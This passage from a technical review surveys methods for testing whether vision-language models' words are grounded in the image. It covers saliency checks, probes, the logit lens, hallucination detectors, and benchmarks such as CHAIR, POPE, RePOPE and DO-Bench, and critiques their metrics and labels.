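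There still seems to be no published check of this kind on heatmaps from generative vision-language models. The closest is a control in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which randomised the language model and the connecting network in four such systems. Accuracy fell to near chance, but the paper studied the alignment of internal representations, not heatmaps. An auditor could adapt the procedure by randomising only the language model and leaving the vision encoder intact. If the heatmap for "racket" still outlined the racket, the outline would have to come from the encoder and would not be evidence of how the language model chose the word.

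*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues' results qualify the claim that they are necessary. A map that stays the same after complete randomisation is useless for an audit, but some similarity after partial randomisation is no reason to reject it.

### Searching for the regions that matter

Subset search looks directly for the regions that do best in insertion and deletion. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, divide the image into regions and score a set S of them by

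G(S) = f(S alone) + 1 − f(I without S)

A set of regions scores high if the model still gives the answer when it sees only those regions, and no longer gives it when they are hidden. Greedy search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. Adding all 64 regions this way means trying 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets, each of which takes two runs of the model.

PhaseWin saves runs by not trying every region at every step. It scores all remaining regions once, accepts the best one, drops those with negligible gains, and puts up to 16 of the most promising on a shortlist. It then rescores only the shortlisted regions. When their gains become small, it scores all remaining regions again and repeats the process.

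Neither search is certain to find the best set. Greedy search has well-known guarantees when each addition brings diminishing returns, but Gu and colleagues prove that these scores lack that property except in trivial cases. For example, a hand may be weak evidence until the racket is also visible. PhaseWin has its own guarantees, but they depend on further assumptions about how evidence combines.

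Gu and colleagues tested both searches on captions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote for 275 COCO photographs. They measured confidence as the average probability of selected words in the caption, each given the words before it.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.525 | 0.546 | – |
| Gradient | 0.537 | 0.532 | – |
| RISE | 0.561 | 0.509 | 5,000 |
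| PhaseWin | 0.635 | 0.452 | 1,413 |
| Greedy search | 0.641 | 0.437 | 4,169 |

PhaseWin performed nearly as well as greedy search with about a third as many runs. There is redundancy here too, since the earlier words of a caption often make the next one likely. Counting only words whose probability depended noticeably on the image widened the gap between greedy search's insertion and deletion scores from 0.20 to 0.31.

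These results also make it look more likely that a technical fault in the earlier experiment caused the flat scores Ky and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With the same model, hiding well-chosen regions clearly separated good maps from bad ones. Redundancy may still be the cause, because captions and short answers are different tasks.

Search can also explain a model's mistakes. For ImageNet photographs that a large CLIP model had misclassified, PhaseWin searched for the regions that supported the wrong label and reached an insertion score of 0.64, compared with 0.41 for RISE.

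The high scores call for some caution because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. This is less circular than rewarding a model for matching human-drawn boxes, since every step measures a real change in the model's output. But a search through more than a thousand masked images can find arrangements that raise the confidence by accident, like the oval that resembles a balloon. An auditor can guard against this by hiding the chosen regions again with a different fill and repeating the search with the image divided differently.

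## Probing hidden states for ungrounded words

Searching for the image regions behind an answer can take thousands of runs of the model. The model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes at each position, are available from the run that produced the answer, so reading them could reveal an ungrounded word while the model is still writing. An investigator can train a classifier to detect some property in these vectors, or use the model's output layer to map them to words.

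### How to train and test a probe

A linear probe is the simplest such classifier. The investigator collects hidden states h from one layer and one position, such as the position where the model answers, and labels each one with the property of interest, such as whether the answer was correct. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, while the vision-language model stays unchanged. The usual score is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher p than a random wrong one.

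A probe's success on its training examples is weak evidence that it can detect ungrounded words. Hidden states in LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to separate 600 examples perfectly almost every time, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore train the probe on one set of examples, choose the layer and settings on another, and test on a third. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of text-only models, found that with the default penalty on large weights, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on training data than on test data. Compressing the hidden states to 512 dimensions reduced the gap to about 0.01, and tuning the penalty also removed most of it.

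A probe that has only memorised words can still score well on a test set from the same source. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. To adapt the idea to images, an investigator could give each object name a random label, such as 1 for "racket" and 0 for "cup", use the same label in every image, and train a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does well, the original probe may have succeeded by memorising which objects the model usually gets wrong.

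Testing on a different dataset is another safeguard. Probes that *Grounding Probes* trained on one dataset scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although the training data included summaries. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) trained a detector on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The detector scored 0.867 on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. A detector trained on Pascal VOC scored only 0.748 on POPE.

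### Translating image tokens into words

The logit lens needs no training. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it for text models in 2020. It takes a hidden state from any layer and applies the output layer as if the model ended there:

z = W · norm(h)

where norm is the model's final normalisation, W its output matrix, and z a list of scores for every word in the vocabulary. At the answer position, these scores show which reply is ahead at each layer. At an image position, they show which words the patch's vector most resembles, as TAM does for the last layer.

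Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the lens to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. In late layers, many tokens decoded to words for the object in their patch, and the method also worked on Qwen2-VL-2B. Some background tokens decoded to facts about the whole image, such as the number of objects. Removing an object's tokens and their neighbours, about 33 tokens on average, hurt the model's ability to identify the object more than removing 40 random tokens or 40 chosen by a gradient method, so the information seems to be located near the object.

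The decoded words can mislead because the output layer predicts the next word. In an example from *LatentLens* (2026), a patch showing a couch decoded to "potato", presumably because of "couch potato". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found patches that decoded to commas, "a" or "in" in late layers. Removing a component common to text made them decode to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The patch may therefore contain information about the racket even if "racket" is missing from the decoded words.

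### Information that a model has but does not use

Image tokens usually come before the question, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the states at image positions therefore can't depend on the question. A probe on these states can show what information they contain, but not what the model uses to answer.

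They measured how often models fail to use such information. Suppose a model outputs "green" for a red traffic light. For each image token inside the light's box, they use the logit lens to rank the names of colours and compute the share of wrong colours that rank below "red". A logistic regression combines these scores from all layers to predict whether the tokens support "red", and another probe tests whether they represent a traffic light. The combined probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The ranking method also beat the alternatives on colours, materials and shapes that were absent from its training data.

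The probe found the right information in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound:

share of errors with unused information ≥ 1 − m / m₋

Here m is how often the probe finds nothing on the original images, and m₋ is how often it finds nothing after noise has partly obscured the object. If m is 15% and m₋ is 60%, the bound is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 75%. The actual bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

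The bound assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the information is absent as when noise partly obscures it. This assumption could fail if the tokens represent a banana but not its colour. The probe might still find "yellow" because bananas usually are, whereas noise would also hide the banana and so remove that clue. It is also unclear what counts as encoded, since a sufficiently powerful classifier could read the colour straight from the pixels. Success with a simpler probe is stronger evidence that the information was accessible to the model.

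Veikherman and colleagues then increased attention to the object's region, which corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the information and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, although about three quarters of the supposedly correctable errors remained.

### The VLM Reliability Probe

Mann and colleagues compared how well several signals predict whether a model's answer is correct, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They call their procedure the VLM Reliability Probe. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) report another version of the same project in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*.

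They averaged the attention weights over heads and answer tokens, then measured how spread out each map was and how many separate clusters it had. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for spread and 0.001 for the number of clusters. The loss of accuracy after hiding the most-attended patches, mentioned earlier, suggests that the models still rely on those patches. But some of that loss may just reflect damage to the image, and there was no comparison with hiding random patches to check this.

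LLaVA's answers help explain the missing correlation. In about 15% of 100 wrong answers, attention was tightly focused on the right object. In about 22% of correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?"

Hidden states predicted correctness much better. The table gives AUROC on the hardest version of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

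| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and clusters of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Lead of the correct answer in the logit lens | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

A neural network trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers reached 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness, but a viewer couldn't see it in a heatmap. Measuring agreement among samples takes ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. The correct answer's lead over other answers is useful only for research, since calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, which isn't available during monitoring.

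The score of 0.956 depends heavily on the choice of layer, since a linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored only 0.620. The two papers describe the main probe differently, one as a logistic regression and the other as a small neural network. If it was a neural network, the result doesn't show that a linear probe could find the information. On VQAv2 and TextVQA, two sets of more varied questions, the probe beat the answer's probability in only three of six comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the probability scored 0.892 and the probe 0.795.

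A probe for correctness can also succeed without detecting grounding. Suppose 500 questions have the answer "yes" and 500 "no", and a model gets 480 of the first group and 350 of the second right. Most of its errors are then wrong "yes" answers, and a detector that flags every "yes" as an error has an AUROC of 0.65. A probe at the answer position could do the same, since it can easily read which answer the model is about to give. Even a perfect probe for correctness would classify the court-detecting model's answer as correct when it rightly reports a racket, although the model relied on the court.

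Logit-lens readings at the answer position suggest at which layers the models' answers form. In LLaVA, the correct answer was not clearly ahead in the first half of the layers, and correct and incorrect cases diverged most at layer 24 of 32. In PaliGemma, they diverged most at layer 14 of 18. In one photograph, PaliGemma attended sharply to a dog with a red collar but answered "no" to whether the dog was wearing one. Support for "yes" had grown up to layer 10, but that gain was gone by layer 14. However, the probability of "no" was only 54.6%, so the output itself already indicated uncertainty.

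### Switching off neurons

Mann and colleagues switched off individual coordinates of the hidden states, which they call neurons, to test whether the models use the information the probe reads. In LLaVA's last layer, they chose the five neurons with the most influence on a sparse probe, which is trained with a penalty so that it relies on few neurons. Switching off all five lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, and on the object-identification subset from 100% to 91.7%. Switching off five random neurons, or any one of the chosen five alone, made no difference. A figure caption in the main paper gives an average drop of 30.1% for single neurons, which contradicts the paper's table.

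Removing neurons affected the other models much less. PaliGemma lost 0.7 points without its top ten neurons and 1.0 point without 1,000 random ones, about half the layer. Qwen2-VL lost nothing without its top ten and gained 2 points without 2,000 of its 3,584. Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA passes its answer through a fragile bottleneck late in the network, while the others spread the information widely. They link this difference to how the models fuse images and text, calling LLaVA late-fusion and the others early-fusion, although all three feed image tokens into the language model.

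The evidence for this contrast is weak. LLaVA's overall drop is a net loss of four correct answers. Even if exactly four answers changed, all from right to wrong, a sign test gives p = 0.125. Qwen2-VL started at 55%, which is close to guessing if the questions had two possible answers, so it had little accuracy to lose. PaliGemma's result is more convincing because it started at 97%. But the LLaVA experiment never removed half a layer at random, so these tests can't establish whether LLaVA would have withstood that too.

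### Scoring each word as the model writes it

A detector for captions has to judge individual words. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida, start from the idea that a model invents objects when it relies on its own earlier words instead of the image. Their Prelim Attention Score adds up the attention from an object word to everything the model has already written:

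PAS = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ a⁽ʰ⁾ⱼ

where H is the number of heads in the first layer and j runs over the earlier words of the caption. A high score suggests a hallucination. Averaged over three models and two datasets, COCO and Pascal VOC, PAS had an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.803 for SVAR, which uses attention to the image.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also measured dependence on the image more directly, by comparing the object word's score given the real image with its average score given other images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, this measure reached 0.766, compared with 0.842 for PAS. PAS's better result is surprising because in the first layer no text position has yet received any information from the image.

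The likely explanation is that models hallucinate more often toward the end of a caption, and PAS tends to rise with every word. If attention were spread evenly over 600 tokens of image and prompt plus the caption so far, PAS would be 10/610, or 1.6%, after ten words and 100/700, or 14.3%, after a hundred. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that a word's position alone detects hallucinations about as well as the best methods. They also deleted the sentences before an object word, which moves the word earlier in the caption, and compared the effect with that of replacing those sentences with uninformative text. The last column shows how much of the fall in each score they attribute to position.

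| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, average of six models | Share of fall due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 0.813 | 93% |
| PAS | Attention to earlier words | 0.812 | 98% |
| Position | Number of earlier tokens | 0.797 | – |
| GLSim | Similarity to the image patches and the prompt | 0.795 | 67% |
| Internal Confidence | Logit lens on image tokens | 0.762 | None |
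| Contextual Lens | Similarity to the image patches | 0.732 | 20% |
| Negative log-likelihood | Low probability of the word | 0.703 | – |

Individual models differ from the averages. On Qwen3-VL-8B, position scored 0.739 and SVAR 0.793, so SVAR added information beyond position. But when a prompt changed where hallucinations occurred, the detectors that depend on position fell almost to chance. If a model mentions a nonexistent racket in its first sentence because the image shows a tennis court, PAS will probably miss the error.

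A word's position in the caption can reverse the apparent relationship between attention and hallucination. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that models attend less to the image when generating hallucinated words than correct ones overall, but more at most individual positions. For example, suppose average attention to the image is 0.30 for correct words and 0.32 for hallucinated ones early in a caption, and 0.10 and 0.12 late in it. If 80% of correct words come early and 80% of hallucinated words come late, the overall averages are 0.26 for correct words and 0.16 for hallucinated ones.

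In *Seeing Or Guessing?*, Clark (2026) reports that the laboratory hopes PAS could eventually support checks in medical imaging and engineering. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested only whether objects named in captions appear in the photos, and left attributes, relations and question answering to future work.

### Separating the image from the preceding text

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, try to distinguish support from the image from support by the preceding text. Their score for an object word o has two parts. Visual Evidence multiplies the word's similarity to the prompt's final hidden state by a gate:

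VE = sim(context, o) · σ(M/τ)

M is the total probability that the logit lens gives the word across all image tokens, and τ is a scale set from unlabelled images. Since M can't be negative, the gate ranges from 0.5 to 1, so missing evidence can at most halve the similarity. Visual Reliance compares the two sources of support:

VR = S_image / (S_image + S_text)

S_image is the word's similarity to the image tokens, with more weight on tokens where the logit lens finds the word. S_text is its similarity to the most closely related earlier words. VisER then takes a weighted average of VE and VR. In one example, a model mentioned toothbrushes in a bathroom that had none. VR was low, even though the scene made toothbrushes plausible. In a skateboarding picture, the word "ski" had a high VR because of the poles and body posture, but a low VE because no patch indicated a ski.

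VisER averaged an AUROC of 0.849 on COCO and 0.839 on Pascal VOC over four models, about three points above GLSim on each dataset. On four more models, including InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, it averaged 0.817 on COCO, compared with 0.774 for PAS. VisER seems to work across models and on two sets of photographs, but both datasets use short lists of common objects. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, because reported scores for the same method vary. For GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured 0.841 and Chen and colleagues 0.835, while Hoang-Xuan and colleagues had reported 0.641.

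When the researchers computed the VisER score with a blank image in place of the photograph, AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.714 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.838 to 0.619 on the 13B version. The drop shows that VisER uses the image, but an AUROC of 0.714 without the photograph means that the words alone reveal many hallucinations. A longer text also contains more related words, which probably makes VR depend on position.

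In *Attribution-Guided Multi-Object Hallucination and Bias Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Samyoun, Xiao and Du (2026) present SHAPLENS, which checks whether the patches inside a particular box support an object's name. It measures how similar each patch is to the name, then uses Shapley values to estimate how much each patch adds to the best match. If the total falls below a threshold, SHAPLENS flags the object as hallucinated. Its accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.84 across four models and two datasets, ADE and COCO.

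Two results give reason to doubt that SHAPLENS transfers so well. On ADE, the CLIP baseline's accuracy rises by exactly 0.0016 from LLaVA-7B to Qwen2-VL and by another 0.0016 from Qwen2-VL to Llama 3.2, and another baseline rises by the same amounts. Separate experiments on different models would rarely give such regular results. Samyoun and colleagues also describe as a strength that hiding part of the image changes the score by at most 0.0003, but a measure of visual support should change if the hidden part contains the object.

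### Tracing a word back to patches with transcoders

Detectors score a word without showing how the image led the model to produce it. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, try to trace this process in Gemma 3-4B. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network that processes every position separately. A transcoder replaces this network and is trained to produce nearly the same output from the same input, with only 64 of its 40,960 features active at a time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state from such features, so it describes the state rather than the computation that produced it.

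To find the patches behind a word, the researchers compute

S = Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · ∇y)

where fᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is what the feature adds to the layer's output, and ∇y is the gradient of the word's score. Adding up the contributions at each image position gives a heatmap, and links between features give a path from patches to the word. In captions for Flickr30k photographs, removing the ten highest-scoring patches lowered the word's probability more than removing ten chosen with sparse autoencoders. The evidence for this comparison consists of examples, without an average over many captions.

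A control experiment paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect on the answer, but this would be true for any heatmap, since no patch matters to the sum. A more informative result is that the traced paths showed hardly any connection between the image and the answer.

The shape of the paths also weakly predicted hallucination. A classifier using five measurements, such as how far back in the text a path reaches, had an AUROC of 0.68 on 150 answers, compared with 0.55 for random guessing. The paths are also hard to interpret, because only four of the 40,960 features responded to a single word and most responded to between 21 and 100 words. An auditor who finds a path from the racket's patch to "racket" therefore can't assume that the features along it represent rackets.

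## Benchmarks for objects that are not in the image

To score a detector of ungrounded words, researchers need to know which words are wrong. For objects, they usually use benchmarks built from COCO photographs, which also test the models themselves. If a model writes that a photograph contains a racket when it doesn't, no region could ground the word, so the failure is certain without a heatmap, but a correct mention doesn't show that the model used the right region.

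### Two scores for captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which consists of two scores:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Lower is better for both. Suppose a photograph shows a woman, a tennis racket and a ball, and a model describes it three times:

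| Caption | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| A woman holds a tennis racket. | 2 | 0 |
| A woman hits a ball near a bench. | 3 | 1 |
| A player with a racket stands between a chair and an umbrella. | 4 | 2 |

CHAIRᵢ is 3/9, or 33%, and CHAIRₛ is 2/3, or 67%. Neither score penalises omissions, so a model that only wrote "a woman" would get 0, the best possible score, on both.

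Rohrbach and colleagues match the words of a caption against the 80 kinds of object that COCO annotates, plus synonyms such as "player" for "person". They count an object as present if annotators outlined it in the image or if one of COCO's human-written captions mentions it. Using only one of these sources produced too many false alarms, because people call many things a "table" that COCO does not label "dining table", and their captions leave out much of what is in a picture.

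Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from models of that time contained a hallucinated object. One model described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A language model given only the preceding words also predicted "fork", while a classifier given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Rohrbach and colleagues then removed components from one captioning model step by step. The errors of the versions that hallucinated more were also more consistent with the language model's predictions, which suggests that these versions relied more on a language prior.

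### Yes-or-no questions

CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the caption prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The second prompt raised CHAIRᵢ from 10.5% to 18.8% and made the captions about 40% longer.

Their alternative is POPE, which replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". The standard version uses 500 COCO photographs, with three questions about present objects and three about absent ones for each. The absent objects come from one of three draws:

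- **Random:** any objects that COCO does not annotate in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the objects that are most frequent in the dataset but missing from the photograph.
- **Adversarial:** missing objects that most often appear together with those in the photograph.

For a photograph of a player without a racket, the random draw might produce "giraffe", the popular draw "car" and the adversarial draw "tennis racket". The court-detecting model would correctly answer "no" for the giraffe but wrongly answer "yes" for the racket. Only the adversarial draw regularly produces objects that the rest of the scene suggests, so it is the hardest for models that rely on the scene or on a language prior. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, was 88.7% accurate on the random draw, 81.4% on the popular draw and 74.4% on the adversarial draw.

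Li, Du and colleagues found the same tendency in captions. They listed the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables in COCO. In captions for photographs containing a dining table, these ten made up, on average, 56% to 66% of the objects that four models hallucinated.

### What a constant "yes" scores

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of present objects that the model reports:

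F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the questions have the answer "yes", so a model that outputs "yes" regardless of the image gets 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Coin flip | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
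| Always "no" | 50.0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA, adversarial | 50.8% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 74.4% | 67.7% | 93.3% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

One real model, MultiModal-GPT, matched the first row exactly on the popular and adversarial draws. F1 alone can be misleading because a model can reach 67% without using the image, so a report should also give accuracy and the share of "yes" answers.

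F1 can mislead even when comparing good models. In a later test of 17 models on POPE, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO wrongly confirmed an average of 311 absent objects per draw, while PaliGemma2-3B wrongly confirmed only 40. InternVL still had the higher F1 (88.8% against 87.4%) because it missed fewer of the objects labelled as present. This ranking is strange for a hallucination benchmark, and accuracy reverses it, with 88.5% for PaliGemma and 87.6% for InternVL.

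### Errors in the labels

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked the COCO labels behind POPE. Two people looked at all 500 photographs again and agreed on a new label for every question.

| Original label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

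COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and missed chairs partly hidden behind a tennis player. Neuhaus and Hein removed cases that depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

An object that usually appears with others in the image is more likely to be present but overlooked in labeling, so bad labels make the adversarial draw look somewhat harder than it is. But they can't explain most of the difficulty. Judging from its scores, InstructBLIP correctly answered about 84% of the questions about absent objects on the random draw and 55% on the adversarial one. Less than 10% of those adversarial questions have wrong or ambiguous labels, so bad labels account for less than 10 of the roughly 28 points between the draws.

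The wrong "yes" labels do more damage because they reward models that say "yes" readily. A model that called the scooter a motorcycle got credit for it. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the 17 models considerably:

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8% (11) | 88.2% (17) |
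| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

Better labels also show that models have little room left to improve on POPE. Many models in this 2025 test were right on more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image. Of those answers, 234 were wrong under POPE's labels, but RePOPE's corrections made 137 of them right and removed another 41 as ambiguous, which left 98.0% of the single-view answers correct. When two systems both score above 95% on the original POPE, the difference between them may come mostly from label errors.

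RePOPE corrects only the labels for COCO images. POPE also has versions with images from A-OKVQA and GQA, which Li, Du and colleagues labeled with an automatic segmentation tool. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses all three sources but has corrected labels only for COCO, so an average over the three still includes questions with uncorrected labels. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding tests such as DASH-B, which has a similar design but makes it harder to tell that an object is absent.

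### A mention is not always a claim

CHAIR treats every object named in a caption as a claim that the object is there. But a caption that describes "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't claim that the image shows any people. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, call such mentions non-assertive and distinguish four kinds:

- **Purpose:** the bench for people to sit on.
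- **Depiction:** "a painting of a ship".
- **Negation:** "no cars are visible".
- **Hedge:** "possibly a remote control".

The study collected 25,497 object mentions from captions by five models. GPT-4o judged from the text alone whether each mention was a claim that the object was in the image, and COCO's annotations showed whether the object was there. Two people then relabelled 250 mentions and agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of them.

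CHAIR counted 46% to 54% of the non-assertive mentions, which don't claim that the object is present, as hallucinations. A newer metric, THRONE, uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies that the object exists. It handles negation much better than CHAIR, but still counted about half of all non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. The twelve internal detectors that Hsu and colleagues tested also flagged many of these mentions.

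This matters more for recent models because they hallucinate less and qualify their statements more. Of 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR counts 25 of these as hallucinations. About 63 of the other 950 are real hallucinations according to COCO's object annotations, but CHAIR counts only 43 of them because it also accepts objects named in the human captions. So 25 of the 68 hallucinations that CHAIR reports, or 37%, are not claims that an object is present. This share ranges from 28% to 37% for the four newer models, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. A developer could therefore lower a model's CHAIR score by training it to hedge less, which would make the captions worse.

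Hedges are the debatable case, since "possibly a remote control" can also count as a weak claim. Hsu and colleagues' percentages describe only clear cases. They discarded about 45% of the candidates, mostly because the word was part of a compound such as "hot dog" or the mention fitted none of the four kinds.

### What yes-or-no questions and object lists miss

CHAIR checks only for COCO's 80 kinds of object, so it doesn't count a scoreboard that a model invents beside a tennis court. It also doesn't count wrong colours or positions. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people mark every hallucination in several models' answers and compared the counts with automatic scores. Invented objects made up 62% of the errors, wrong attributes 20% and wrong relations 15%.

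For four models, the correlations between CHAIRᵢ and the human error count were −0.05, 0.04, −0.29 and −0.32, so a worse CHAIR score never clearly went with more errors. Each correlation is based on only 50 images, so values between about −0.28 and 0.28 are hard to distinguish from zero. The researchers' own score compares all the objects, attributes and relations in an answer with a detailed annotation of the image. Its correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.33, which is better but still weak.

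Yes-or-no questions avoid the need to interpret captions, but a model may answer them differently from how it describes an image. Li, Du and colleagues checked this for POPE. Of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP said were absent when asked, none appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did. The "no" answers of these two models were therefore almost always consistent with their short captions.

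Vision-language models can be less accurate in longer conversations than when answering direct questions. Li, Wang and colleagues had a language model play a user with a practical goal, such as finding the restroom in a restaurant, and question each model over several turns. They then turned the model's statements into yes-or-no questions and asked the same model to answer them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 66.9% of the direct questions correctly, but its statements in the conversation had been right on only 58.4% of the same points. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 61.7% and 58.5%. Both models therefore sometimes asserted things in conversation that they denied when asked directly.

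Some of the conversation's questions were traps that asked about absent objects or had false premises, which makes errors more likely. Removing them lowered the average CHAIRᵢ of three models only from 48.6% to 45.2%, still well above the 29.1% for the models' ordinary captions. Keeping a model's earlier answers in its context also raised its error rate as the conversation went on.

### DO-Bench: perception or pressure from the text?

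A POPE score doesn't show why a model missed an object or invented one. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate poor perception from the influence of the text. They used an image generator to create 124 scenes, each with an unexpected object. They then made a second version of each scene by erasing an object that a viewer would expect to see.

For each of the two objects, the model gets one plain question and three that begin with a false statement. For the unexpected object, the user suspects, believes or is certain that it is not in the image. The statements about the erased object are meant to push the model toward "yes". Two further questions use close-ups of the unexpected object, first with its neighbours and then alone. This makes ten questions per scene and produces two scores:

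PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ (miss rate with neighbours + miss rate alone)

PriorRobust = 100 − ½ (average miss rate + average false-alarm rate)

PriorRobust averages the miss rate and the false-alarm rate over the plain question and the three statements, giving half weight to the first and last. Suppose a model misses the unexpected object in 10% of scenes on the plain question, then in 20%, 40% and 60% as the statements get stronger. Its average miss rate is (5 + 20 + 40 + 30)/3 = 31.7%. If its average false-alarm rate for the erased object is 9.2%, its PriorRobust score is 79.6.

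| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7% | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |

These frontier models from around the start of 2026 still answered 11% to 15% of the questions incorrectly, so DO-Bench is less saturated than POPE. But its two scores don't cleanly separate the causes of errors. PerceptionAbility uses only objects that are present, so a model that always says "yes" gets 100. InstructBLIP-7B, despite its very low accuracy, scores higher on it than GPT-5.2. PriorRobust includes the plain question, so a model that errs in 20% of cases whatever the user says gets 80, even though the user's statements have no effect on it.

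The "prior" in PriorRobust is a sentence in the prompt, so the benchmark measures whether a model accepts a user's false statement. It does not measure the effect of language priors learned in training. A model could ignore the user's statement and still report an absent racket because the image shows a court.

The underlying curves are more informative than the scores. In four InternVL2.5 models, stronger statements increased misses at every view of the object, and closer views reduced misses for every statement. If a model misses an object in the whole scene but finds it in a close-up, an auditor can infer that the model can recognise the object but failed to use that region of the scene. Wang, Chen and colleagues report the same general trends on 50 real photographs, so the generated images are less likely to have caused them.

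### PVFH-Bench: questions with a false premise

A question can also assume that an absent object is present. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) study this problem using images that contain a similar object. For each of 258 COCO photographs, they used Qwen3.5-Plus to pick a visible object and an absent lookalike, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Each photograph has four questions. The percentages are averages over ten models, five of which also ran in a reasoning mode.

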